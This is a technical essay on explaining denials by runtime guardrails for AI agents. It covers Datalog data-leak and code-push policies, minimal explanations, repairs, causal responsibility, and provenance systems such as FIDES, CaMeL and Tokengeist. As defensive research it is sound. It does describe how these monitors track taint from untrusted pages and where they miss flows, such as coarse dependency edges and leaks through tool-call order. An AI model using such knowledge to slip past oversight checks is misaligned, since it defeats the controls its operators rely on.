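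Delta debugging comes from software testing, where it shrinks an input that makes a program crash. It divides the input into chunks, then tests each chunk alone and the input without each chunk. When it can't remove any more chunks, it divides the input into smaller ones. For n events, it needs at most n² + 3n tests, or 90,900 for 300 events, although it often needs far fewer.

Delta debugging also works for rules with "not", because it does not assume that adding events always preserves the verdict. For these rules, it guarantees only that removing any single remaining event loses the verdict, though removing two together might still preserve it. For rules without "not", the result is subset-minimal, but delta debugging's worst case is worse, so there is little reason to use it.

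A monitor that can already produce a witness should therefore start from that witness and test its events one by one. QuickXplain is more useful when the engine returns only verdicts, because the search then has to start from the whole run.

### Subset-minimal and smallest

Both minimal sets in the example have four events, so both are also smallest. If m4 had also drawn on a sub-agent's summary of a third untrusted page that the main agent never read, then that page, its summary, r3, m4 and a5 would form a subset-minimal set of five events. Testing r1 and r2 first would lead to this set, even though sets of four events exist.

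Finding a smallest set is easy when the policy is fixed and has no recursion. *Causality and Minimal Supports* shows that the size of a minimal set then has a limit that does not grow with the record. This means there are only polynomially many minimal sets, and a program can compare them all.

The data-leak policy is recursive, but its smallest explanations are still easy to find. Each explanation must contain a route to the email from an untrusted input and another from a sensitive input. The two routes must meet at some event, which may be the email itself. For each possible meeting point, we add the lengths of the shortest route from an untrusted input, the shortest from a sensitive input and the shortest onward to the email. The smallest total gives a smallest explanation.

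Finding the fewest messages and tool calls that explain why a rule fired is NP-hard in general. *Explaining Wrong Queries Using Small Examples* (2019) proves this for finding the fewest records on which two queries give different answers. The proof encodes the vertex cover problem, which is to find the fewest nodes that touch every edge of a graph. The queries in the proof grow with the graph, but a guardrail's rules stay the same as the record of messages and tool calls grows.

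A different policy shows that finding a smallest explanation can be hard even when the rules are fixed. Suppose a rule against bulk export flags an email once every file on a list has reached it. Recursive rules can check the list one file at a time. If the email draws on several messages that each quote some of the files, a smallest explanation uses the fewest messages that together quote every file. Finding those messages is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard.

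*Is Integer Linear Programming All You Need for Deletion Propagation?* (2024) describes another version, whose aim is to remove as many records as possible without changing a query's result. For joins that use each table only once, earlier research had established which queries are easy in this sense and which are hard. Because this version preserves the whole result, it would suit a developer who wants to cut a recorded run down to a small test case that still reproduces all its denials.

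There is a similar gap in description logics, which are languages for writing ontologies. *Can You Tell the Difference?* (2025) studies explanations of why a statement holds for one individual and not for another. For one type of explanation, a program that can call a reasoner can find a subset-minimal one in polynomial time. For another type, deciding whether the difference can be kept below a given size is NP-complete, even in the simple language EL.

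A guardrail's explanation rarely needs the smallest set of events. Readers will hardly notice a fifth event, but they will notice if the explanation names an obscure page when a familiar one would have worked.

### Choosing among several explanations

Size is only one way to rank explanations. *Hausdorff Reductions and the Exponential Hierarchies* (2024) defines a minimal explanation relative to any chosen ordering of fact sets, with set inclusion as one case. A guardrail's developer can choose an ordering based on what the reader is likely to recognise or be able to change.

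When we test events one at a time, the order of the tests sets such a preference. We leave out events tested early whenever possible, so the ones most worth showing should be tested last. If we test from newest to oldest, we leave out r2, and the explanation names r1, which the sub-agent opened first. The user may remember asking for r1, whereas r2 was only a link on it. Fixing the order also ensures that a replay gives the same explanation.

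We can also check whether this is the only minimal explanation by running the rules once for each event in it, each time on the full record without that event. If the denial disappears every time, no other minimal explanation exists, because another one would lack at least one of these events, and the denial would remain when that event was removed. For {a5, m4, r3, r1}, the denial disappears without m4 or r3 but not without r1. The monitor can therefore report to the user that file r3 was necessary for the denial, whereas r1 was one of several possible sources of the taint.

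### A sufficient set is not a list of things to fix

An explanation that names r1 shows what was enough for a denial, but changing that page's label would not unblock the email, because r2's label would still trigger the rule. To prevent the denial, we have to change at least one item in every sufficient set.

With the edges as background, the minimal sufficient sets are {x, s, u1} and {x, s, u2}. A hitting set contains at least one fact from each. The minimal hitting sets are {x}, {s} and {u1, u2}, and these are the repairs that work by removing facts.

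| Repair | What it could mean in practice |
|---|---|
| {x} | Send the email to an internal address instead |
| {s} | Correct a wrong label on r3, or redo the work without the file |
| {u1, u2} | Correct wrong labels on both pages, or redo the work without either |

The repairs describe a corrected label or a different run. Deleting a true fact from the record to get the email through would defeat the guardrail. Other policies also allow repairs that add a fact, such as an approval.

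If the edges could be wrong too, there would be eight minimal repairs: {x}, {s}, {d1}, {d4}, {u1, u2}, {u1, d3}, {d2, d3} and {d2, u2, d5}. The last one includes d5 because of the route through both pages.

We can find a minimal repair by reversing the earlier procedure. We remove all the facts that may change, then put them back one at a time, leaving out any fact that brings back the denial. If we restore x and s first, we have to leave out both u1 and u2, but if we restore u2, u1 and s first, we have to leave out only x. So we should first restore the facts that the reader would least like to change.

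*Causality and Minimal Supports* proves that the minimum number of removals needed to lift a verdict is the size of the smallest hitting set. Finding that number can be hard even when the explanations are small. Suppose a company has a rule that denies any email containing both documents from a listed pair. If the list is treated as background, every minimal explanation has two facts. Choosing the fewest documents to leave out is then the vertex cover problem. The paper uses a rule of this form to prove that finding the fewest removals is NP-hard.

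For rules that only follow paths, the smallest set of edges to remove is a minimum cut, which standard network-flow algorithms find in polynomial time without listing the paths. In the earlier run with 20 stages and more than a million witnesses, removing two edges is enough to keep the taint from reaching the last summary. For the data-leak policy, we can compute one cut for the taint and one for the secret and use the smaller, because breaking either condition lifts the denial. Removing x alone also lifts it.

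The repair with the fewest changes is not necessarily the most useful. Replacing the recipient is a single change, but it doesn't help if the email is meant for a customer. Correcting two wrong page labels may be less trouble.

### Causes and responsibility

A list of repairs does not directly rank the individual facts. *The Complexity of Causality and Responsibility for Query Answers and non-Answers* (Meliou, Gatterbauer and colleagues, 2010) adapts Halpern and Pearl's general theory of causation to rank them for query results. It divides the records into exogenous ones, which are the background, and endogenous ones, which are possible causes.

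An endogenous fact is a counterfactual cause if removing it alone removes the result. It is an actual cause if removing some set of other endogenous facts, called a contingency set, leaves the result in place but makes the fact a counterfactual cause. An actual cause has responsibility 1/(1 + k), where k is the size of its smallest contingency set. Any other fact has responsibility 0.

With the edges as background, the denial gives these values:

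| Fact | Smallest contingency set | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| x | empty | 1 |
| s | empty | 1 |
| u1 | {u2} | 1/2 |
| u2 | {u1} | 1/2 |

If we remove either page label, the denial depends on the other. All four facts are causes of the verdict under the rules, but that does not show whether page r1 influenced the model.

Meliou and colleagues illustrate the idea with a film database. A user thinking of Tim Burton asks for the genres of films by directors named Burton, and is surprised to see Music and Musical among the answers. The lineage of these two answers contains 137 records. For Musical, the film *Sweeney Todd* and three directors named Burton share the highest responsibility, 1/3, while several films by the less famous Burtons have 1/5. The ranking shows that the query was ambiguous. A guardrail developer could find an overly broad label in the same way.

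*Causality and Minimal Supports* proves that a fact is an actual cause exactly when it belongs to some minimal sufficient set, and a counterfactual cause exactly when it belongs to every such set. Facts that appear only in loops are therefore not causes. In the delegation example, p and q have responsibility 0 for Trusted(A), and r has responsibility 1.

*Causes for Query Answers from Databases* (Bertossi and Salimi, 2016) defines a closely related measure, the necessity degree, which is 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal repair that includes the fact. This gives 1 for x, from the repair {x}, and 1/2 for u1, from {u1, u2}. Necessity degree equals responsibility for rules without "not", because adding a fact to its smallest contingency set gives a minimal repair. A responsibility of 1/2 therefore means that any minimal repair that includes the fact has at least two changes.

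If all nine facts are endogenous, d5 has responsibility 1/3. It matters only for the route through both pages, so the denial doesn't depend on it until both d2 and u2 are removed. *Causality and Minimal Supports* gets the same value for a five-edge graph with the same structure.

Finding counterfactual causes takes only one evaluation per fact, but the other calculations can be much harder. Bertossi and Salimi show that, for some fixed recursive policies, deciding whether a fact is an actual cause is NP-complete, and so is deciding whether its responsibility exceeds a given threshold. Meliou and colleagues had found that, without recursion, actual causes are easy to compute, but responsibility can still be hard. A monitor can therefore routinely mark the facts with responsibility 1 and leave the full ranking until a developer investigates.

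### How the background changes the ranking

One objection to these measures is that they depend on which facts we hold fixed. Suppose we add u2 to the background along with the edges. The minimal sufficient sets {x, s, u1} and {x, s, u2} become {x, s, u1} and {x, s}, and the first is no longer minimal. The responsibility of u1 falls from 1/2 to 0, although nothing about page r1 or the run has changed. A team could therefore remove the blame from one source by declaring another fixed.

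Meliou and colleagues treat the division as part of the question. They call it application-dependent and suggest that the user start with every record as a possible cause, then narrow the choice. Bertossi and Salimi give an example in which a table of authors is less reliable than a table of journals, so someone looking for an error would treat only the author records as possible causes. In the same way, 0 is the right value for u1 if the developer is certain about u2, since correcting u1 could not then lift the denial. But the explanation must state what the monitor held fixed, or a reader could take the 0 to mean that r1 was harmless.

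The values also depend on how finely the system records events. If the browsing tool had returned page r2 in two parts, each with its own untrusted label, the responsibility of u1 would fall to 1/3, because two labels would have to be removed before the denial depended on u1. The four values in the table add up to 3, so they are not shares of blame, which would add up to 1.

Bertossi and Salimi mention other criticisms of responsibility and an alternative called causal effect. The causal effect of a fact is how much its presence raises the probability of the result, assuming that each endogenous fact is present with probability 1/2, independently of the others. For the denial, it is 3/8 for x and s and 1/8 for u1 and u2. The order is the same as for responsibility, but x now counts three times as much as u1 instead of twice. An explanation for a user should therefore avoid these numbers and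 give the repairs, such as "both page labels would have to change".

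## Rules that fire because something is missing

Many guardrails deny an action because an approval, a confirmation or a check is missing from the record. Palumbo and colleagues give a one-line FORGE rule that denies a call to a protected service if it has no approval. Their airline policy denies any reservation change that the user has not confirmed. The facts that are present explain little in such cases, because a permitted call or change would have them too.

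### A blocked code push

Palumbo and colleagues also used FORGE to control a coding agent in Copilot Chat, an assistant in Microsoft's VS Code editor. The agent can edit files, run commands and push code to a shared repository, where it reaches other people and systems. The policy blocks a push until security scanners have checked the recent edits. One scanner looks for passwords and keys, another checks third-party packages for known flaws, and a third does static analysis, which searches code for vulnerabilities without running it.

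These rules are a shortened version of the static-analysis gate:

```
Covered(e)   :- Edit(e), Scan(s), Pass(s), DependsOn(s, e).
Uncovered(e) :- Edit(e), not Covered(e).
Deny(a)      :- Push(a), Uncovered(e).
```

An edit is covered if a passing scan depends on it. Scanning first and editing afterwards therefore doesn't satisfy the rule. (The full version also requires the push to depend on the scan.)

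Suppose the agent makes edit e1 and runs scan s1, which passes. It then makes edit e2, runs scan f3, which fails, and attempts push p4. These events occur in one conversation, so each depends on every earlier one. The engine derives Covered(e1) from s1 but cannot derive Covered(e2), so it derives Uncovered(e2) and then Deny(p4).

### When the engine can conclude "not"

Under the closed-world assumption, Datalog treats a fact as false if it is neither in the record nor derivable from it. The engine must therefore finish deriving Covered facts before it uses "not Covered". Otherwise it could mark e1 as uncovered only because it had not yet processed s1. Stratified negation guarantees that a suitable order exists by dividing predicates into layers and allowing "not" only on predicates in a lower layer, which the engine has already completed. Here, Covered is in a lower layer than Uncovered and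 Deny.

*Determination Provenance* (2026) divides the use of "not" into two steps. The first is a commitment that a set of derivations is complete, and the second is ordinary derivation from that commitment. An explanation that a rule fired because a scan was missing therefore depends on the set being complete.

FORGE's monitor waits for the recorded events to arrive before it checks an action. Palumbo and colleagues note that it may still check against an incomplete graph if a method starts several tasks at once and FORGE does not intercept their messages. Under the data-leak rules, a missing event can only hide a violation. Under the push gate, a missing edit could wrongly allow a push, and a missing scan could wrongly block one. "No passing scan is on record" is therefore a safer explanation than "nobody ran a passing scan".

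### Near misses

The proof tree of Deny(p4) has two positive leaves, Push(p4) and Edit(e2), and a third leaf, "not Covered(e2)". Some theories of explanation give no reason for the third. Cabalar, Fandinno and Fink (2014), in *Causal Graph Justifications of Logic Programs*, treat "not" as absence of proof and derive no justification from it. They argue that this makes it easier to extend a set of rules later. The explanation for p4 would then consist of only the push and e2. A developer could see from it which edit needs attention, but not why neither scan was good enough.

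That requires a why-not explanation of Covered(e2). Only one rule can derive this fact, so we can try each event in the record as s. Edit(e2) holds in every case.

| Event tried as s | Scan(s) | Pass(s) | DependsOn(s, e2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | yes | yes | no |
| f3 | yes | no | yes |
| p4 | no | no | yes |
| e1 | no | no | no |
| e2 | no | no | no |

The two scans are near misses because each meets all but one condition. Scan s1 passed but came before e2, and f3 came after e2 but failed. A developer who remembers a passing scan, or a scan after the last edit, will want to know why it did not count.

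The number of failed conditions depends on how the rule is written. FORGE's full policy combines the conditions for a passing scan into one predicate. With that version, p4 also fails only one condition, so the push itself would appear as a near miss. Considering only scans as candidates, or counting failures among the base facts, helps avoid this.

Some policies contain only Allow rules and block everything else by default. A blocked request then has no Deny fact to explain, so the explanation only has to answer "why not Allow?". Palumbo and colleagues enforced such a policy in MALADE, a multi-agent system that looks for links between drugs and health problems. An agent may read US drug labels only if it has a supervisor's approval from the same session and acts for a user with the right role. FORGE blocked 40 requests in 15 trials because every delegation to the agent started a new session,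 which needed a new approval. An approval from an earlier session would be a near miss, since it fails only the same-session condition.

A near miss can appear in an explanation only if the system recorded it. Another FORGE policy requires a vice-president's approval before an agent shares project data with a client. The record lacks an approval whether the vice-president refuses or does not reply. If the system also recorded refusals as events, the explanation could show which happened, and the agent could avoid asking again after a refusal.

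### How PUG finds the failed conditions

In *Efficiently Computing Provenance Graphs for Queries with Negation*, Lee, Köhler and colleagues (2016) describe a method that builds such explanations automatically. They later extended it in *PUG*. The method explains why a fact is absent by explaining why its negation holds, so one graph can include both present and absent facts.

Explaining an absent fact means showing at least one failed condition in every possible rule application. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with a query for pairs of cities that are connected by train with exactly one change and have no direct train. Seattle to New York is not in the result. The data contains four cities, so the explanation has four failed applications, one for each city as the place to change. It omits the lack of a direct train because that condition held and did not contribute to the failure.

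To explain Uncovered(e2), the method rewrites the policy in five steps:

1. **Fill in the constants.** The variable e becomes e2 in the rules for Uncovered and Covered, so the program does not search for scans of e1.
2. **Mark the outcomes that matter.** Uncovered(e2) is present, so only successful applications of its rule are relevant. The "not" reverses the mark, so only failed applications of the Covered rule are relevant. Within a failed application, any single condition may hold or fail.
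3. **Create firing rules.** These produce a row for each rule application, with the values of its variables. For a failed application, the row also shows which conditions held. Scan s1 gives "yes, yes, yes, no" for the four conditions of the Covered rule, and f3 gives "yes, yes, no, yes". The firing rule also checks that Covered(e2) really is absent. Without this check, the method would report that f3 does not cover e1, which is true but irrelevant because s1 does.
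4. **Check the connections.** A row may satisfy its own firing rule without being part of an explanation. For example, a train from New York to some city helps explain a trip to Seattle only if another train goes from that city to Seattle. In the push example, there is nothing to remove.
5. **Draw the edges.** The remaining rows become a graph. A failed application gets edges only to its failed conditions.

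With the Deny rule added at the top, the result for the blocked push is:

```
Deny(p4)
|-- Push(p4)
`-- Uncovered(e2)
    |-- Edit(e2)
    `-- no Covered(e2)
        |-- with s1: no DependsOn(s1, e2)
        `-- with f3: no Pass(f3)
```

The rewritten policy is a Datalog program. Lee and colleagues' software translates it into SQL, the standard database language, and runs it on an ordinary database.

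### Choosing the candidates

The method needs a set of values to try for s. A record may also contain file names, user names and line counts, and an explanation that a line count is not a passing scan would be useless. Lee and colleagues point out that if the train table had a column of prices, the method could return a price as the place to change trains. They let the user choose the permitted values for each column, which by default are the values already in it. If a variable appears in several columns, its value must be permitted in all of them.

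Under the default, the explanation for the push gate would leave out the scan that failed. The variable s appears in Pass(s), and s1 is the only event with a Pass fact, so the method would never try f3. To include the failed scan, the policy writer has to permit every scan in the Pass column.

If the agent had run no scans, there would be no candidates, and the branch under "no Covered(e2)" would be empty. This is logically correct, since the rule has nothing to apply to, but a reader could mistake the empty branch for a software fault, so the program should report that the record contains no scan.

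### What the rewriting saves

An earlier method, provenance games, builds a graph of all present and missing facts before processing the user's question. The train rule has three variables, so even four cities give 4³ = 64 rule applications. Lee and colleagues did not implement the full method and timed only the step that lists all combinations of values, so their figures are lower limits on its running time. Their data were pairs of co-authors from DBLP, a computer science bibliography.

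| Variables in the rule | 100 pairs | 1,000 pairs | 10,000 pairs | 100,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.043 s | 0.171 s | 14.0 s | over 10 min |
| 3 | 0.294 s | 285.5 s | over 10 min | over 10 min |
| 4 | 56.1 s | over 10 min | over 10 min | over 10 min |

The running time of Lee and colleagues' method grew roughly in proportion to the size of the data for why questions. For why-not questions, it grew with the square of that size, because the size of the explanations did too. They left why-not questions about rules with many variables to future work, since the answers would first need summarising.

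A guardrail's record is much smaller. In a run of 300 events, the Covered rule has 90,000 combinations of e and s. Asking about one edit reduces this to 300, and if the run contains ten scans, only ten of those are worth trying. Explaining the push gate therefore takes little computation, but a rule that joins five or six events could still produce a very long list.

### Absent facts and recursive rules

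PUG does not support recursion. The push gate doesn't need it here because the record lists every dependency directly, but rules about delegation usually do. Justification graphs, which replace proof trees in policies with "not", can handle recursion.

*Lazy Model Expansion* (2014) defines these graphs formally. The same fact cannot be both present and absent in a graph, and any endless path must go through absent facts.

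The condition on endless paths matters for circular delegation. In the earlier example, agent A is a root of trust, and A and B delegate to each other. Suppose agents C and D also delegate to each other, but neither is a root of trust and neither A nor B delegates to them. If a rule denies requests from untrusted agents, the monitor will block C's requests.

C and D are each untrusted partly because the other is. This loop is acceptable because it contains only absent facts. The explanation consists of six missing facts: Root(C), Root(D), and the four possible delegations from A or B to C or D. Adding any one of them would make C trusted.

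The choice of semantics affects how hard an explanation is to check. *Why-Provenance for Datalog with Negation*, by Bogaerts, Calautti and colleagues, finds that the usual treatment of stable models does not always explain results well. The paper proposes an alternative whose explanations stay closer to the facts in the database, but recognising a witness is then PSPACE-complete. A stratified policy can use the well-founded semantics instead, which gives the same verdicts and keeps the problem NP-complete.

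### A symbol for each absence

The provenance polynomials in the earlier sections can't express "not", because a semiring has no subtraction. One solution is to add an operation similar to subtraction. Another, from Grädel and Tannen, is to give each base fact two symbols, one for its presence and one for its absence. The product of the two is 0, since a fact cannot be both present and absent. *PUG* describes this second solution and connects it to the paper's own graphs.

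The method first moves every "not" inwards until it applies only to base facts. For example, "not (A and B)" becomes "not A, or not B". This turns each product in the original expression into a sum and each sum into a product.

For the blocked push, let g stand for Push(p4), h for Edit(e2), k for DependsOn(s1, e2) and n for Pass(f3). The symbols ~k and ~n stand for the absence of k and n. Each candidate scan contributes one factor, the sum of its failed conditions. Here each sum has only one term.

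```
not Covered(e2) = ~k · ~n
Uncovered(e2)   = h · ~k · ~n
Deny(p4)        = g · h · ~k · ~n
```

The verdict has one witness, made up of two present facts and two absent ones. If we set ~n to 0, meaning f3 passed after all, the expression becomes 0 and the denial disappears.

The paired symbols can also represent facts that are still undecided. Suppose the agent could run another scan, s5, before pushing again. Let a stand for Scan(s5), b for Pass(s5) and c for DependsOn(s5, e2), and let g now stand for the new push. The new scan adds a factor:

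```
Deny = g · h · ~k · ~n · (~a + ~b + ~c)
```

The monitor will deny the new push if s5 does not happen, fails, or does not depend on e2. If all three facts are present, the sum in the brackets is 0 and this rule no longer blocks the push. *PUG* supports the same reasoning in its graphs by adding a third label, "undetermined", to the labels for present and absent. A user can then set each undetermined fact to present or absent without rebuilding the graph.

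### Why deleting events gives the wrong answer

Removing events one at a time, as in the previous section, is unreliable for rules with "not", because it can create a violation. For example, if we remove the approval message from the record of a permitted call, the rules will deny the call.

The same thing happens with the blocked push. We keep p4 and test the other events in this order:

| Test | Event removed | Result |
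|---|---|---|
| 1 | s1 | still denied, leave it out |
| 2 | e2 | still denied, leave it out |
| 3 | f3 | still denied, leave it out |
| 4 | e1 | no denial, put it back |

The procedure returns {p4, e1}, which attributes the denial to e1, the one edit that passed its scan. Removing s1 in the first test left e1 uncovered, so e2 was no longer needed for a denial. The result meets delta debugging's guarantee, because removing e1 from it would lift the denial, but it explains a violation that did not occur in the real run.

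A valid test must preserve the relevant absences as well as the relevant events. We can list both kinds of fact and mark an item as undetermined instead of deleting it. The item is unnecessary if the verdict follows no matter which of the undetermined facts are true. If s1 and f3 are the only candidate scans, the four facts in the polynomial are together enough to guarantee the verdict, and none can be left undetermined.

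Twenty undetermined facts produce more than a million cases to check. *PUG*'s third label provides a shortcut. If the graph labels the verdict as present despite the undetermined facts, the verdict holds in every case. If the label is "undetermined", the verdict might still hold in every case, for instance because one rule fires when a fact is present and another fires when it is absent. The shortcut may therefore leave an unnecessary item in the explanation, but it won't remove a necessary one.

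### Repairs that add facts

The repairs in the previous section removed facts. Removing e2 would also lift this denial, but the agent presumably made the edit for a reason, so adding the missing scan would be a more useful repair.

Abduction starts from a desired conclusion and works backwards to facts that would produce it. Becker and Nanz proposed it for authorization policies, where a refusal often means that someone lacks a credential. Some forms of provenance already contain this information. *Answering the "why" in Answer Set Programming* (2018), a survey of explanation methods for a language related to Datalog, describes one such form, in which each justification specifies a change to the program that would give the statement in question the desired truth value.

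To make Covered(e2) true, abduction needs an event that satisfies all the conditions on s. It can either complete one of the two near misses or introduce a new scan.

| Proposed addition | Number of new facts | Is it acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| DependsOn(s1, e2) | 1 | No, because s1 finished before e2 existed |
| Pass(f3) | 1 | No, because the scanner reported a failure |
| Scan(s5), Pass(s5) and DependsOn(s5, e2) | 3 | Yes, if the scan really takes place and passes |

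The two smallest repairs are absurd, so a program that looks for the fewest additions will choose a bad repair. Near misses help explain the denial, but completing one may require changing something that has already happened.

The policy writer can prevent this by listing the kinds of event that may still happen, such as a new scan, a user's confirmation or a supervisor's approval. The program must treat past events, their order and their results as fixed. It can also check integrity constraints, which are rules that every valid record must satisfy. For example, two events can't depend on each other. Lee and colleagues suggest, as future work, using such constraints to rule out derivations that could never succeed.

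Some additions would satisfy a rule but are forbidden. For a blocked request in MALADE, abduction might yield an addition that gives the user the role required for drug data, but an agent should not seek extra permissions just because a request failed. The list of permitted additions must therefore specify who may make each one. In the push gate, the result must come from the scanner, so the agent cannot satisfy the rule by claiming that its code passed.

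A less obvious risk is that an explanation can encourage a customer to lie. Under FORGE's airline policy, a customer can cancel a booking if it was made within the last 24 hours, is in business class or is for a flight the airline has cancelled. A customer with insurance can also cancel for health or weather reasons. Suppose an insured customer who booked by mistake asks why the agent can't cancel. The easiest fact to add would be an illness, which the customer could then falsely claim. Palumbo and colleagues' test cases include a customer who describes an accidental booking as a "change of plans" to get round the rule. A program should not suggest facts that depend only on the word of someone who benefits from them.

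Even an acceptable addition may take more work than the rule's wording suggests. In Palumbo and colleagues' example of a blocked push, the scanner found an SQL injection flaw, which lets a user's input alter a database command. Scanning the same code again would have produced the same result, so the agent had to rewrite the code first. That edit also needed a passing scan. The agent ran the static analysis and the secret scan, and pushed again after both passed.

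When a policy uses "not", adding an event that lifts one denial can cause another, so a monitor should test a proposed repair by adding all its events to a copy of the record and running every rule. The test can confirm that a passing scan would be enough to allow the action, but the agent still has to run the scanner to find out whether the code passes.

### Rules that add up numbers

With the push gate alone, the agent could make a long series of edits and scan them only at the end, when early mistakes are hard to trace. Palumbo and colleagues therefore added a rule that blocks further edits once the unscanned ones total more than 1,000 lines.

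Suppose the agent makes four unchecked edits of 400, 350, 200 and 300 lines, in that order. The first three total 950 lines, so the monitor allows the fourth. That edit brings the total to 1,250, so the monitor blocks the next one. The only subset-minimal set that exceeds the limit contains the edits of 400, 350 and 300 lines, which total 1,050. Any other three edits total 950 lines or fewer.

A passing scan of any one of these three edits would bring the total below the limit, but a passing scan of only the 200-line edit would leave 1,050 lines. By the definitions in the previous section, the 200-line edit is not a cause of this denial. The explanation should still list it as unchecked, because the push gate will require a scan of it later.

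Minimal sets are less useful when there are many small edits. Suppose the agent makes 100 edits of 10 lines each and then one of 500 lines. The large edit and any 51 of the small ones together exceed the limit, so there are about 10²⁹ minimal sets, and none explains the denial better than the others. PUG does not support sums. For this kind of rule, a program can just report the total, the limit and the unchecked edits, largest first.

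## Whether the named messages influenced the agent

The edge d2 records only that page r1 was in the model's context when the model wrote m4. It doesn't show that r1 affected the email, though a user who reads that r1 was part of the reason for the block will probably conclude that it did.

### What a may-depend edge covers

Suppose all the web material in m4 had come from r2 and none from r1. The record would contain the same nine facts, because FORGE links each message to the model's whole history. The explanation could therefore still name r1.

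Deleting d2 would not lift the denial, because the taint could still reach m4 through r2. But if m4 had used neither page, a developer who knew this could also delete d3, which would lift the denial. More precise edges can therefore change the verdict as well as the explanation.

In a long conversation, an untrusted page that stays in the context taints everything the agent writes after reading it. It can also taint the user's messages. No event inside the system produces these messages, so FORGE records each one as depending on the latest message the user could see. Palumbo and colleagues call this a convention and make no causal claim for it, but the taint rules treat it like any other edge. A request that follows a tainted reply is therefore tainted, even if the user has changed the subject.

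It is also hard to define what counts as ignoring a page. If the model left a product out of the email because, according to r1, it had been withdrawn, then r1 changed the email in a way that a search for copied text would miss.

### Separate edges for each field

Recording dependencies for each part of an action makes the edges finer. *AgentArmor* (2025), which applies program analysis to agents' runs, gives the example of a user who asks to see today's calendar events. The agent first has to look up the date. The date in its calendar tool call comes from that lookup, but the choice of tool comes from the user's request.

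Similarly, the email a5 could have separate edges for the choice of tool, the recipient and the body. A policy could then require the recipient to come from the user but allow the body to draw on the web. Palumbo and colleagues tested two kinds of rules on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated workspace, travel, banking and Slack tasks. The agent completed 62.5 per cent of the harmless tasks under rules about individual actions and arguments, and 33.2 per cent under rules about the whole context.

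Each field of a tool result can have its own label too, as in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025). For example, a mail server can authenticate a sender's address, so a policy might treat the address as trusted but not the body of the message. The added work is mostly in setup, since someone has to decide how to label each tool's output and write code to do it.

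Labels on fields do not help much once the model has read all the fields. The model writes a tool call after processing its whole context, and nothing in the output shows where each field came from. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes tracking labels through a language model as an open problem. The current fallback is to give the output the labels of all its inputs, but then the recipient and the body of a5 would again have the same edges.

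### Hiding tool results from the model

Costa and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses actions. Their system, FIDES, compares the label of each field in a tool result with the label of the conversation so far. If a field would make the conversation less trusted, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass that name as an argument in a later call, and FIDES inserts the contents just before the call runs.

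Under this scheme, the main agent could fetch both web pages and then send an untainted email containing only material from r3. If the email needed a summary of the pages, a second model without tool access would write it into another variable. The body would then depend on both pages, but the recipient and the decision to send would not. The data-leak policy would still block a5, because its body combines web text with the sensitive file.

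Sometimes the main model needs information from a page to choose the next step. It can open the variable, which makes the whole conversation untrusted, or send the second model a question with a restricted answer, such as yes or no. FIDES can include the type of answer in the label, so a policy could accept an action if an untrusted page influenced it only through one yes-or-no answer.

This precision reduces the number of tasks the agent completes. The table shows the percentage of AgentDojo tasks completed with GPT-4o without an attack. In the basic planner, each output inherits the labels of everything in the context.

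| Tasks | Basic planner, no policy checks | Basic planner, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Coarse labels do little harm in the travel tasks, since the policy lets many tools run in an untrusted context. FIDES did worse there because GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. Its travel score rose to 68 per cent with OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model. Failures are harder to avoid in the more than 40 per cent of banking and Slack tasks where the right next step depends on what a tool returned, because the model has to see at least part of that output.

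FIDES also does not track the information that an agent's choice and order of tool calls can reveal. Someone who can watch those calls may infer something about the data that influenced them, and an explanation built on FIDES's labels would not show that flow.

### Tracking values through a program

In CaMeL, another system from 2025, a model writes a program from the user's request, and an interpreter tracks each value as the program runs. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of provenance in agents, describes this as isolating control flow (which steps run) from data flow (what passes between them).

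*SPA* (2026) shows how labels can follow such a program. Its checker goes through the steps in order, keeping one label for each variable and another for the current control context. The research in the example run could look like this:

```
page1 = fetch(start_address)
for link in page1.links:
    page2 = fetch(link)
report = read_file("r3")
```

The links on page1 determine what the loop does, so everything inside the loop takes on page1's label. This gives the edge d5 from r1 to r2. The program reads the file outside the loop, so an email that uses only `report` has no edge from either page.

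If the program asks a language model to summarise several values, the summary still inherits all their labels and the control context's label. The edges are therefore just as coarse within that step, although the model sees only the values passed to it. The method also needs a program, which limits where it works. *CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) could not apply CaMeL to a benchmark in which the agent converses with a user.

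### Estimating which messages mattered

Other systems leave the agent unchanged and estimate which parts of the context it used. *RTBAS* (2025) divides the history into marked regions and can use a language model as a judge of which regions the next output depends on. This needs an extra model call, and the judge can be wrong. The regions it reads may also contain an attacker's text.

Costa and colleagues describe a safer variant by Siddiqui and colleagues. After identifying the messages that influenced a response, this variant discards the response and generates a new one from those messages alone. If the analysis wrongly leaves out r1, the new m4 may be worse, but its text cannot draw directly on a page the model did not receive.

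*Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) traces a phrase in an agent's reply back through the conversation. An attribution method scores each earlier turn, for instance by how much attention a model gives it when processing the phrase. Tokengeist selects up to three turns and repeats the process for any that the agent wrote. If a turn is a tool result, Tokengeist moves to the call that produced it. Tracing stops at messages from the user.

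In one example from the paper, an airline agent promises a full refund through travel insurance. A single pass gives the highest score to the result of the cancellation, which doesn't mention insurance. The recursive trace goes back to the message in which the user gave a health reason for cancelling.

Tang and colleagues tested the method on 3,970 phrases from 685 conversations. In the customer-service conversations, the two best attention-based methods found an average of 18 per cent of the original sources in a single pass and 87 per cent with recursion. Finding the exact edges was harder. With one of these methods and a Llama model, the F1 score, which accounts for both missed and spurious edges, rose from 20.3 to 52.5 out of 100.

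These scores measure agreement with reference graphs, not what actually influenced the agent. Language models produced those graphs, and people reviewed a sample. Tang and colleagues point out that no true record of a conversation's provenance exists. GPT-4.1 wrote the customer-service conversations, but smaller open models traced them, because attention weights are not available through a closed service. On a smaller set of phrases, the Llama model had an F1 score of 58.7 when it traced conversations it had written itself.

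Each step of an attention-based trace takes one pass through the model. With the default limits of three turns per step and eight steps, the upper bound is on the order of 3⁸, or 6,561, passes. The method merges repeated visits to a turn, so a conversation of 27 turns, about the average in these tests, should need far fewer.

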